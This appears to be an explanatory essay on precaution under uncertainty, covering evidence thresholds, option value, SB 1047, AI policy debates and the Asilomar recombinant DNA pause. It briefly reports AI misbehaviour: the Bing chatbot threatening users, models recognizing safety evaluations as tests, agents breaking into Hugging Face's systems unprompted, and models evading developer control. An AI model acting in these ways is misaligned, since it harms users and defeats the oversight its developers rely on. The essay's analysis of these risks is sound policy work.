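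The death toll from the shutdown is also uncertain. The government was urging people to save electricity, so higher prices may not explain all of the drop in heating. The estimate also omits deaths from air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel. In the abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell and colleagues keep the finding about cold weather but drop the comparison with deaths from the accident.

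If higher prices did cause the deaths, Japan could have subsidised winter heating or restarted the safest reactors sooner, instead of keeping every reactor running or leaving households to pay.

### Why these collections cannot give an error rate

Hansen and Tickner write that false alarms are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". Their evidence cannot support that comparison. Most of their 88 cases came from a few works by critics of regulation, and the European Environment Agency mostly chose its histories because harm had followed a warning, so neither collection is a fair sample of warnings.

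An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose institutions received 1,000 warnings, of which 100 were right:

| | Institution acted | Institution did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning was right | 60 | 40 |
| Warning was wrong | 180 | 720 |

The institutions missed 40 of the 100 true warnings (40%), and 180 of their 240 measures (75%) responded to false alarms. An environmental campaigner could cite the first figure to call them reckless, and an industry lobbyist could cite the second to call them hysterical. Both figures are correct, but a historian who had collected only the missed warnings or only the false alarms could not calculate either percentage.

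Missed warnings are easier to identify than false alarms. A missed warning leaves victims, who may sue or demand an inquiry. When a government bans a harmless product, sales stop and few people have a reason to keep studying it, so no one may ever discover the mistake. People can also mistake a successful precaution for a false alarm, because the harm it prevented never occurs.

To estimate both error rates, researchers would have to select warnings without regard to how they turned out. They could list every warning that reached a particular regulator over ten years, including forgotten ones, and record what the regulator did. Once the science had matured, experts who did not know how the regulator responded could judge which warnings were right. Some warnings would remain unsettled, and the researchers would have to report how much the results would change if all of these proved true or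 all proved false.

According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a Resources article about a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified, and judged a generation later whether the warnings had been true. Warnings that reached the press from scientists at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. But the sample is small. Even if the 31 cases were chosen at random, an estimate that half of all warnings were true would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Lawless's list also includes only warnings that became public controversies, so it would leave out a warning like Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos, which officials ignored.

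Drug regulators could study false alarms more easily, because their databases already hold the reports behind every safety flag, including flags that proved unfounded. Other regulators could keep a similar register at little cost, recording each warning they receive, its date, the evidence for it and their response.

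## How much evidence is enough to act

In March 1976 Russell Alexander asked what evidence would make the US government store the swine flu vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, and nobody answered. A simple calculation can answer questions like his, using the cost of the measure, the harm it could prevent and the strength of the evidence.

### A threshold for action

Suppose a regulator is considering a measure that costs *C* whether or not the hazard is real. A real hazard will cause a loss of *L*, and the measure would prevent a share *e* of it. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, the measure is worth taking, on average, when

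*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability above which the measure is worth its cost.

Suppose two industries use a new waterproof coating that may be poisonous. Raincoat makers could switch to another coating for $5 million. Makers of firefighters' suits have no good substitute, so a ban would cost them and the fire services $30 million. If the coating is poisonous, it would do $100 million of harm in each industry, and a ban would prevent 80% of that harm. The expected benefit of a ban exceeds its cost when the probability that the coating is poisonous is above 5 / (0.8 × 100), or 6.25%, for raincoats and 30 / (0.8 × 100), or 37.5%, for firefighters' suits.

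Experience suggests that 2% of such coatings are poisonous, which is too few to justify either ban. The regulator then orders a test that detects 80% of poisonous coatings but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 coatings, 20 would be poisonous, and the test would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 16 of the 114 flagged coatings would be poisonous, so one positive test raises the probability that a coating is poisonous to about 14%. A second positive test raises it to about 57%, if the two tests' errors are independent.

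| Evidence | Probability that the coating is poisonous | Raincoats (threshold 6.25%) | Firefighters' suits (threshold 37.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 2% | Allow | Allow |
| One positive test | 14% | Ban | Allow |
| Two positive tests | 57% | Ban | Ban |
| One positive and one negative test | 3.5% | Allow | Allow |

If the regulator bans the raincoat coating after one positive test, there is an 86% chance that the ban is a false alarm. The ban is still the right decision, because it saves about $11 million on average and costs $5 million. A regulator that weighs savings against costs in this way will raise many false alarms about hazards that are cheap to avoid, so counting its false alarms won't show whether it is too cautious.

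### Limits of the rule

The 2% starting figure came from experience with similar coatings, but nobody has such experience with a really new technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, because there is no past data to check the estimate against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as examples of people who want more evidence before governments act.

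People who disagree about the starting figure can still use the rule by checking whether their disagreement changes the decision. After one positive test, anyone who started above about 0.8% should support the raincoat ban, and anyone who started above about 7% should support the ban on suits too. Two officials who started at 1% and 6% should therefore both ban the coating in raincoats but not yet in suits. After a second positive test, both should ban it in suits as well.

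Two signals often share a flaw, in which case the second adds less evidence than it seems to. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, described a study that asked ulcer patients in hospital about recent crises at home and compared them with hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients would therefore report more crises even if crises were unrelated to ulcers, and repeating the study would give the same wrong answer. In the coating example, suppose that a harmless coating that tests positive once has a 50% chance of testing positive again, because both laboratories use the same breed of rat. Two positive tests would then raise the probability of harm to only about 21%, too little to justify the ban on suits. Reassuring results can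 share a flaw as well. If an AI model recognizes two safety evaluations as tests, passing both is little more reassuring than passing one.

The rule also stops being useful when the possible loss has no upper limit. If the coating could do a million times as much harm, the threshold for the suits would fall to about one in 2.7 million. Nobody can tell a probability that small from one ten times larger or smaller, and the manufacturers could point to an equally unlikely catastrophe that the ban might cause. Philosophers such as Gardiner require that a disaster be realistic before it counts, and this is one reason to do so.

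Finally, the rule adds up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them. Suppose the raincoat makers would bear the whole cost of switching but only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits for example. Their own threshold would be 62.5%, so they would keep using the coating even after two positive tests. The makers of the suits, in the same position, would not switch even if they were certain the coating was poisonous. According to the European Environment Agency, two researchers who examined company behaviour in the *Late Lessons* cases found that carrying on had looked profitable to the industry in virtually all of them. Under the agency's definition of the precautionary principle, decision-makers should consider how the pros and cons are distributed.

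The threshold compares acting now with never acting, although a regulator can often wait for another test.

### Hill's differential standards

Hill's 1965 address to doctors who specialized in illnesses caused by work is famous for nine points to consider before deciding that one thing causes another, such as how strong the association is and whether different kinds of study find it. He said that none was indispensable, but the European Environment Agency complains that people still use a missing point to deny that a hazard exists. When a disease has many causes, studies will often disagree even if the chemical under study is one of the causes.

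At the end of the address, Hill turned to the question of when to act. He thought that doctors should judge the science without regard to the consequences, but that those who had to act on it would need "differential standards":

- "Relatively slight" evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness.
- "Fair" evidence might be enough to replace an oil at work that probably caused cancer.
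- It would take "very strong" evidence to make people give up smoking or burn a fuel they disliked at home.

Even for smoking, he did not think officials had to answer every critic first.

Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, read Hill's argument as an early case for weighing expected gains against expected losses. They take him to mean that a measure that does more good than harm on average is worth taking without statistical proof, while a very costly one needs more certainty. They add that Hill, who had studied economics, did not spell out a modern decision theory. They also call his morning sickness example badly chosen, because he assumed that a mistaken restriction would do "no great harm" and ignored the women who wanted relief. Bendectin, a popular morning sickness drug, was withdrawn from sale and later rehabilitated.

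Hill's three examples differ mainly in the cost of the measure, *C*, and he said little about the size of the loss, *L*. For smoking, the loss was large. By his figures, lung cancer each year killed 0.07 of every 1,000 doctors who did not smoke and 2.27 of every 1,000 who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day. Forcing people to stop smoking would have been a heavy burden on them, but printing a warning on the packet would have cost little. By the threshold rule, the warning could therefore have been justified by much weaker evidence than forcing people to stop.

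### From fire insurance to criminal trials

Laws and institutions already use different standards for different purposes. The European Environment Agency arranged some of them by the probability it thinks each one implies:

| Strength of evidence | Probability | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 90–99% | Criminal trials ("beyond all reasonable doubt") |
| Strong | 65–90% | Ordinary trade restrictions that protect health, under World Trade Organization rules |
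| Moderate | 33–65% | Many civil trials ("balance of probabilities"); the European Commission's "reasonable grounds for concern" |
| Weak | 10–33% | Sweden's "scientific suspicion of risk"; provisional trade restrictions under World Trade Organization rules |
| Very weak | 1–10% | Household fire insurance |

One positive test on the coating would establish a scientific suspicion, and two would meet the civil standard of proof. A third independent one would raise the probability to about 91%, just inside the range for criminal trials. Households buy fire insurance on much weaker evidence because the premium is small compared with the loss of a home. They are more cautious than the threshold rule requires, since insurers charge more than they expect to pay out.

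Sweden's 1973 chemicals law let regulators act against a substance on scientific suspicion alone. The manufacturer then had to show beyond reasonable doubt that the substance was safe. In 1984 British Nuclear Fuels set up a scheme that based workers' compensation on the probability that radiation had caused their illness. It paid part of the compensation when the probability was between 20% and 50%, and all of it above that.

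The agency's percentages are rough, and one is misleading. The agency puts "statistical significance" in the 90–99% range, but a significant result does not mean that a hazard is 90% likely to be real. Suppose 2% of the substances a study examines are hazardous, and the study detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the usual cut-off for significance. A significant result then raises the probability that a substance is hazardous from 2% to only about 25%.

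Scientists can cause confusion if they don't say which standard of evidence they are using. In 2010 a study in 13 countries found suggestions of more brain tumours among the heaviest users of mobile phones, but reported that errors and biases ruled out a conclusion about cause. On the same day, the BBC reported that there was no proof of a risk, and the *Telegraph* reported that using a phone for half an hour a day increased the risk.

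### Evidence-based AI policy and California's SB 1047

AI researchers began arguing about standards of evidence in earnest in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

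*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani, Arora and 15 other academics, argued that "highly committal" policies should rest on a high standard of evidence. It called for research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. It also called for more transparency from developers and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse.

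The threshold rule supports much of this. A costly measure needs a higher probability of harm, and harm that would happen without AI should not count towards *L*. But a large enough loss can justify even a costly measure on modest evidence. The group's principle refers only to how committal the policy is, so it leaves out the size of the loss.

Five days after the article appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

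- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security.
- It applied strict standards to large models even when they did basic tasks, and took no account of whether people used them in risky settings.
- It was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

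Newsom nevertheless wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California might have to act alone. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17 academics, and others to help with the missing analysis.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped write it. He complained that Newsom had criticized it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's main effect would have been modest. A company that spent $100 million on a model would have had to write, publish and follow its own safety rules.

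The two sides disagreed about the cost of the bill as well as the evidence. Suppose the safety plans would have cost companies $100 million and prevented a tenth of the harm from a $100 billion disaster. Requiring them would have been worthwhile if the chance of the disaster was above 1%. If the bill had also driven away innovation worth $5 billion, the threshold would have been 51%. Two people who agreed about the danger could therefore have disagreed about the veto if they estimated the bill's cost differently.

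### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard makes evidence harder to get. They first describe how existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers favor what is easy to measure, so they study openly offensive statements more than subtle prejudice in how models describe people. Many also depend on the industry. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 academics had company ties that their own article did not disclose. The group later added a note saying that some authors had other affiliations, but did not list them.

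Research can concentrate on known hazards even when no company is steering it. In *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Grandjean counted articles in 78 environmental journals from 2000 to 2009. Lead, whose dangers were already well known, had 8,926 links to articles. Thirteen chemicals that US regulators considered most in need of study had 352 in total, and five of them had none.

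These biases make a lack of evidence less reassuring. In the coating example, a negative result from the original test, which catches 80% of poisonous coatings, would lower the probability of poison from 2% to about 0.5%. If the test caught only 20% of them, a negative result would lower the probability only to 1.8%. Bias of this kind gives a regulator a reason to get a better test, but it does not show that a hazard is real.

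Casper and colleagues want to get better evidence through *process regulation*, which governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to assess risks and record the results. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their systems. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but in their view it is a reason to adopt a process rule. They would accept size or cost as a rough way to decide which models a process rule covers, because a mistake would mean only some unnecessary paperwork.

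They list 15 objectives, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. Nine of the 15 simply require developers to document something. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court, so a company may not keep such records unless the law makes it. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025:

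| | Objectives met | Partly met or proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Brazil's score is too high because it counts a bill as law when only the Senate had passed it. The American score leaves out state laws, and California has since started to require incident reports.

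The weakest part of Casper and colleagues' case is the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels. They print recent arguments against AI regulation next to old ones from those debates and challenge readers to tell them apart. The arguments are similar, but people are sometimes right to ask for more evidence. Alexander asked for more in 1976, and the government would have done better to listen. Casper and colleagues may also be too quick to call the cost of process rules negligible. A single registration form costs little, but 15 sets of duties would cost more, and those duties would produce useful evidence only if regulators had the staff to read the reports.

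### Common ground and the replies of 2026

The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both want developers to disclose more, outsiders to test models and someone to collect reports of incidents. Both would ask for stronger evidence before a government restricts what AI companies can do. In July 2025 the 17 academics and three others restated their case, this time listing their ties to companies. They acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used calls for evidence to delay action, and recommended compulsory disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for independent researchers.

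Both camps could also accept deciding in advance how to respond to particular evidence. The 17 had proposed a "blueprint" matching possible developments, such as a dangerous new capability, to policies. Casper and colleagues found the group's milestones too vague to be useful. A 2024 commentary in Transformer, an AI policy publication, suggested making the blueprint concrete through if-then commitments, which tie stated safeguards to stated capabilities. It said that people who call for evidence should name the findings that would change their minds.

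People still disagree about how much to do before the evidence arrives. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post clarified in January 2026, objects that predictions of AGI within a few years rest on stories and improvised models. That may be a reason to give such predictions little weight, but the threshold rule has no minimum standard for evidence. A weak argument can still raise a probability slightly, which may be enough to justify a cheap measure. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) rejects both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad restrictions based on speculation. It recommends acting on the best available evidence and revising the rules later. Most people in the dispute could accept that recommendation because it sets no standard for how good the evidence must be.

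In 2024, members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. There had still been no such disaster by December 2026, but AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. People who had thought such behaviour purely hypothetical should now think a catastrophe more likely than they did, though the break-in does not establish that one is likely.

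Companies can also influence which evidence reaches regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring into US AI policy, cites earlier warnings about *information capture*, in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by submitting large amounts of complex information. It distinguishes *issue advocates*, who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a policy they already favour, from *honest brokers*, who use it to widen the range of options. Even honest brokers can cite only published evidence, and AI companies keep much of the evidence about frontier models internal.

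Transparency laws are meant to make more evidence available, but Bengio and colleagues caution that the existing ones are too new to show how useful they will be. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in a 2026 essay that governments should start with such laws and add stricter rules if the evidence supports them. A reply in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, welcomed this as a safeguard against premature regulation. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accepted that laws are hard to undo, but argued that the plan was too slow given Amodei's own forecast that powerful AI was only one or two years away. If the first useful disclosures took a year and a binding law took two more, the law would take effect after the systems it was meant to control had already been built.

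## Whether to act now or wait and learn

A government can often wait until it knows more instead of applying the threshold rule straight away. Both sides in the debate over AI argue for waiting until the risks are clearer. Opponents of regulation want governments to delay new rules, and people who fear the technology want companies to delay deploying it.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a choice between preserving wild land and developing it, when nobody knows how much people will later value the wilderness. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that the benefits of development should therefore exceed its costs on average by enough to make up for losing the chance to use what people learn later. The value of keeping a choice open until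 more is known is called *option value*. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year, showing that planners who treat the averages of uncertain quantities as certain take irreversible steps too often. Both results hold even if nobody dislikes risk.

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. Deploying it now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period whatever the truth. In the second period it brings another 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 60 if it is harmful. On average, deploying now is worth

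10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = 6

That looks worthwhile, but the government can do better by waiting if scientists will know by the end of the first period whether the technology is harmful. It gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and then deploys the technology only if it is harmless, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8.

All of that 8 comes from learning. Without new information, deploying in the second period would be worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60), or −4, so the government would do best not to deploy and get 0. If scientists might not settle the question in time, waiting is worth 8 times the probability that they do, so it beats deploying now only if that probability is above 75%. Waiting has no value if nobody does the research, as happened with leaded petrol.

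Either of two changes to the example reverses the answer. If the government can limit the loss to 20 by withdrawing the technology early, deploying now is worth 14. If people can learn the truth only by using the technology, waiting is worth 0, and deploying now is better even if deployment is permanent.

| | Deploy now | Wait | Deploying now is better if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
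| Nobody learns the truth | 6 | 0 | 29% |
| Research reveals it; deployment is permanent | 6 | 8 | 17% |
| Research reveals it; early withdrawal is possible | 14 | 8 | 50% |
| Only use reveals it; deployment is permanent | 6 | 0 | 29% |
| Only use reveals it; early withdrawal is possible | 14 | 0 | 67% |

Expecting to know more soon can be a reason for more caution or for less, depending on whether the government can withdraw the technology after deployment. If research will reveal whether the technology is harmful, the acceptable chance of harm falls from 29% to 17% when deployment is permanent, but rises to 50% when the government can withdraw it.

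Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich worked out a more general condition in 2000. They asked whether a society should emit less today of a pollutant that builds up over time, such as carbon dioxide, if it expects to learn more about the damage. Better information will help society cope with whatever has built up, which makes today's emissions less worrying. But society may also learn that it needs drastic cuts, which will be easier if less has built up. Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Leaving aside limits on undoing past emissions, expected learning justifies more precaution only if people's *prudence* (how much more they set aside when the future is uncertain) is more than twice their *risk aversion* (how much they dislike the uncertainty itself), as economists measure them. In the formula economists most often use for these attitudes, that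 requires people to be less averse to risk than many studies find. Pollution that nobody can remove is a further reason for caution, but not always a decisive one.

### Learning with time or through use

Two economic models of AI give nearly opposite advice, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does more damage than good, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. People learn this at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. A sector should switch once its gain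 at that moment exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster)

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back.

In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and a sector that had switched would then have a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. On these figures, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years before switching, and full adoption takes about 40 years. The wait is long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one and its advantage grows by only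 0.6% a year, so little is lost by waiting at first.

If the new technology pulls ahead by 1.8% a year instead, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement would slow adoption. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, so a faster-improving technology would also do more harm. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. The result would not follow if a more powerful technology did no more damage than a weaker one.

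Companies in this model adopt the technology too early if left to themselves, because they count only the damage they would have to pay for. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but officials would need to know a great deal about each one. Officials could instead ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. This is cruder, but it can still be better than leaving companies free to choose.

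In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it. In his two-period model, a planner decides how widely society adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of its possible uses in which people have adopted it, so it rises from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

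Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does 30 of damage in each. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt it only if the chance of harm was below one third. Now suppose the chance is 40% and the planner can reverse the decision. Adopting AI everywhere in the first period loses 2 on average, but the planner learns whether it is harmful and withdraws it if so. There is a 60% chance that it is harmless and brings 10 in the second period, which adds 6 on average. The expected total is −2 + 6 = 4, so it makes sense to try AI even though the planner expects it to do more harm than good at first.

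If adoption is irreversible, the best choice is often partial. Take the same figures and give the second period the same weight as the first:

- At a 30% chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere. One who expected to learn through use would start with about 58% of possible uses.
- At 35%, the first planner would not adopt AI at all, and the second would start with about 46% of uses.

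The prospect of learning leads an optimistic planner to adopt the technology more slowly and a pessimistic planner to adopt it faster. In both cases, the planner would adopt it fully in the second period if no harm had appeared.

The two papers differ mainly on where evidence of harm comes from, which varies from one harm to another. Gans thinks that testing in advance works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same once in use, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. Generative AI in schools, for example, might discourage students at first but later give them personal teaching. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention schools, where they think AI may be impossible to remove once it is in use. If both papers are right, education ministers can learn about AI's effects only by using it in schools, but may then be unable to remove it. This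 is a good argument for starting with some schools and measuring what happens.

A limited trial can be very worthwhile. In the 20% example, suppose that using the technology at a tenth of full scale would reveal whether it is harmful. Even if the trial could not be reversed, it would be worth 1 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 6), or 7.8, compared with 6 for deploying the technology everywhere. But a small trial may miss a rare harm, as drug trials often do.

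The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme shows how well learning through use can work. Paralysis among recipients was probably too rare for trials to detect, but it appeared quickly and was unusual enough to attract attention, and officials could stop the injections at once.

Asbestos met none of these conditions. In both models, a period without observed harm counts as evidence that a technology is safe, but asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. Ten years of use without a death would have been almost no evidence of safety, and the number of people exposed would have kept growing. People also learn little from using a technology if nobody independent is measuring its effects, as with leaded petrol.

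### Rules that are hard to undo

Waiting has option value only if the government can end the pause. In the 20% example, a pause that ends when the truth is known is worth 8, but a permanent ban is worth 0. A temporary ban that nobody lifts is no better than a permanent one. The false alarm over irradiated bacon, for example, delayed new uses of food irradiation in the United States for more than a decade.

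*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives examples of rules that technology overtook. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If Governor Newsom had signed the bill, changing the $100 million threshold would have taken another bill and probably many months. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers soon made most of it irrelevant.

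A decision to forbid regulation can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025 Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to lift the ban early or to pass its own law regulating AI in the meantime. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress should override state laws only after deciding on a national policy.

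These examples concern American legislation, which is unusually slow. An agency can often change its own rules faster than a legislature can change a law, so Winter and Bullock would let agencies define which models a law covers. They accept that this gives unelected officials more power, and that US courts have been limiting how much Congress can delegate.

### Building capacity before choosing rules

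Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, and Bullock, a researcher there, call their strategy *radical optionality*. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The case for it rests on four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
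- A technology this important to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

If the fourth assumption is right, a government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will be too late. Winter and Bullock therefore want developers to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to the national government, with outside audits to follow. They also want protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken, and more spending on government testing, protecting AI models from theft and hiring experts. They say Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and that even Britain spends far too little.

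In the 20% example, this kind of capacity gives waiting some value because it raises the chance that somebody will learn the truth in time. It also makes deployment less risky by helping officials notice harm early, so it is useful whether a government restricts AI or leaves it alone. Some of it takes little effort. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the equivalent of one email every few months.

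Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money". They argue that the stakes would justify the cost of a measure even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. That reasoning would support almost any programme with a small chance of helping, so a finance minister couldn't use it to decide which ones to fund.

They also answer the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Most of their proposals let a government gather information, and elected politicians would supervise the agencies. The proposals exclude broader emergency powers because a government could use those against its opponents or law-abiding companies.

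A harder problem with this strategy is that companies will continue to deploy AI while governments prepare, and won't be able to undo all of it. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies. Winter and Bullock accept this kind of risk partly because new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than most technologies could support everything Winter and Bullock propose and still want to restrict the steps that are hardest to reverse.

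### The cost of delay when AI improves quickly

Waiting is riskier when the technology changes in the meantime. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that *time horizons*, the lengths of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a government took 18 months to respond to a warning, the horizon would double five times at that rate. A horizon of four hours at the time of the warning would grow to 128 hours, which is more than three weeks' work for a person.

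The factor of 32 depends on the trend continuing, and it is sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tried different ways of handling uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% each time. Changes of up to 10% would put the factor between about 23 and 47. The choice of tasks can matter more. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the factor over 18 months from about 33 to 71.

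A 32-fold increase also doesn't mean that models become 32 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

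Time horizons show even less about danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so they are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Time horizons also don't measure whether a model would try to evade its developer's control, who has access to it or how good the defences are. If a cyberattack takes an expert ten hours, a rise in the time horizon from 1 hour to 32 could bring it within reach of anyone with the model, while another 32-fold rise, from 20 hours to 640, might make little difference. The same improvement could also help defenders find the weakness first.

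The trend does show that a slow response can make a reversible decision irreversible in practice. In the 20% example, deploying now was better when early withdrawal kept the loss to 20. If officials reacted so slowly that the loss exceeded 50, waiting would be better again.

The strongest reason to prepare is that it could let a government respond faster. If a government could respond in 3 months instead of 18, and the trend held, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 32 before it acted. More experts and better information would help officials recognize a danger sooner, but they would save little time if the government still had to pass a law before it could act.

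## Early action that began with limited measures

A restriction can start quickly if it is narrow and the people it affects will accept it. Scientists and governments placed such limits on recombinant DNA experiments and CFC use before anyone had proved that either did harm. Scientists are now trying to do the same with mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 researchers had an easy way to join DNA from different species, and many laboratories could make the resulting *recombinant DNA*.

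In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signatories admitted that they were judging a possible risk with hardly any data. Nobody could enforce the pause, but as far as anyone knows, scientists kept to it. In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo calls the response "remarkably swift".

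The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that nearly all the work could resume, with precautions that matched its estimated risk. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as safety cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. *Summary Statement*, the meeting's published conclusions, rated the biological barriers as the most significant. These barriers still work when someone makes a mistake with the physical ones. The statement also said that the matching of precautions to hazards would need to be reviewed "from time to time".

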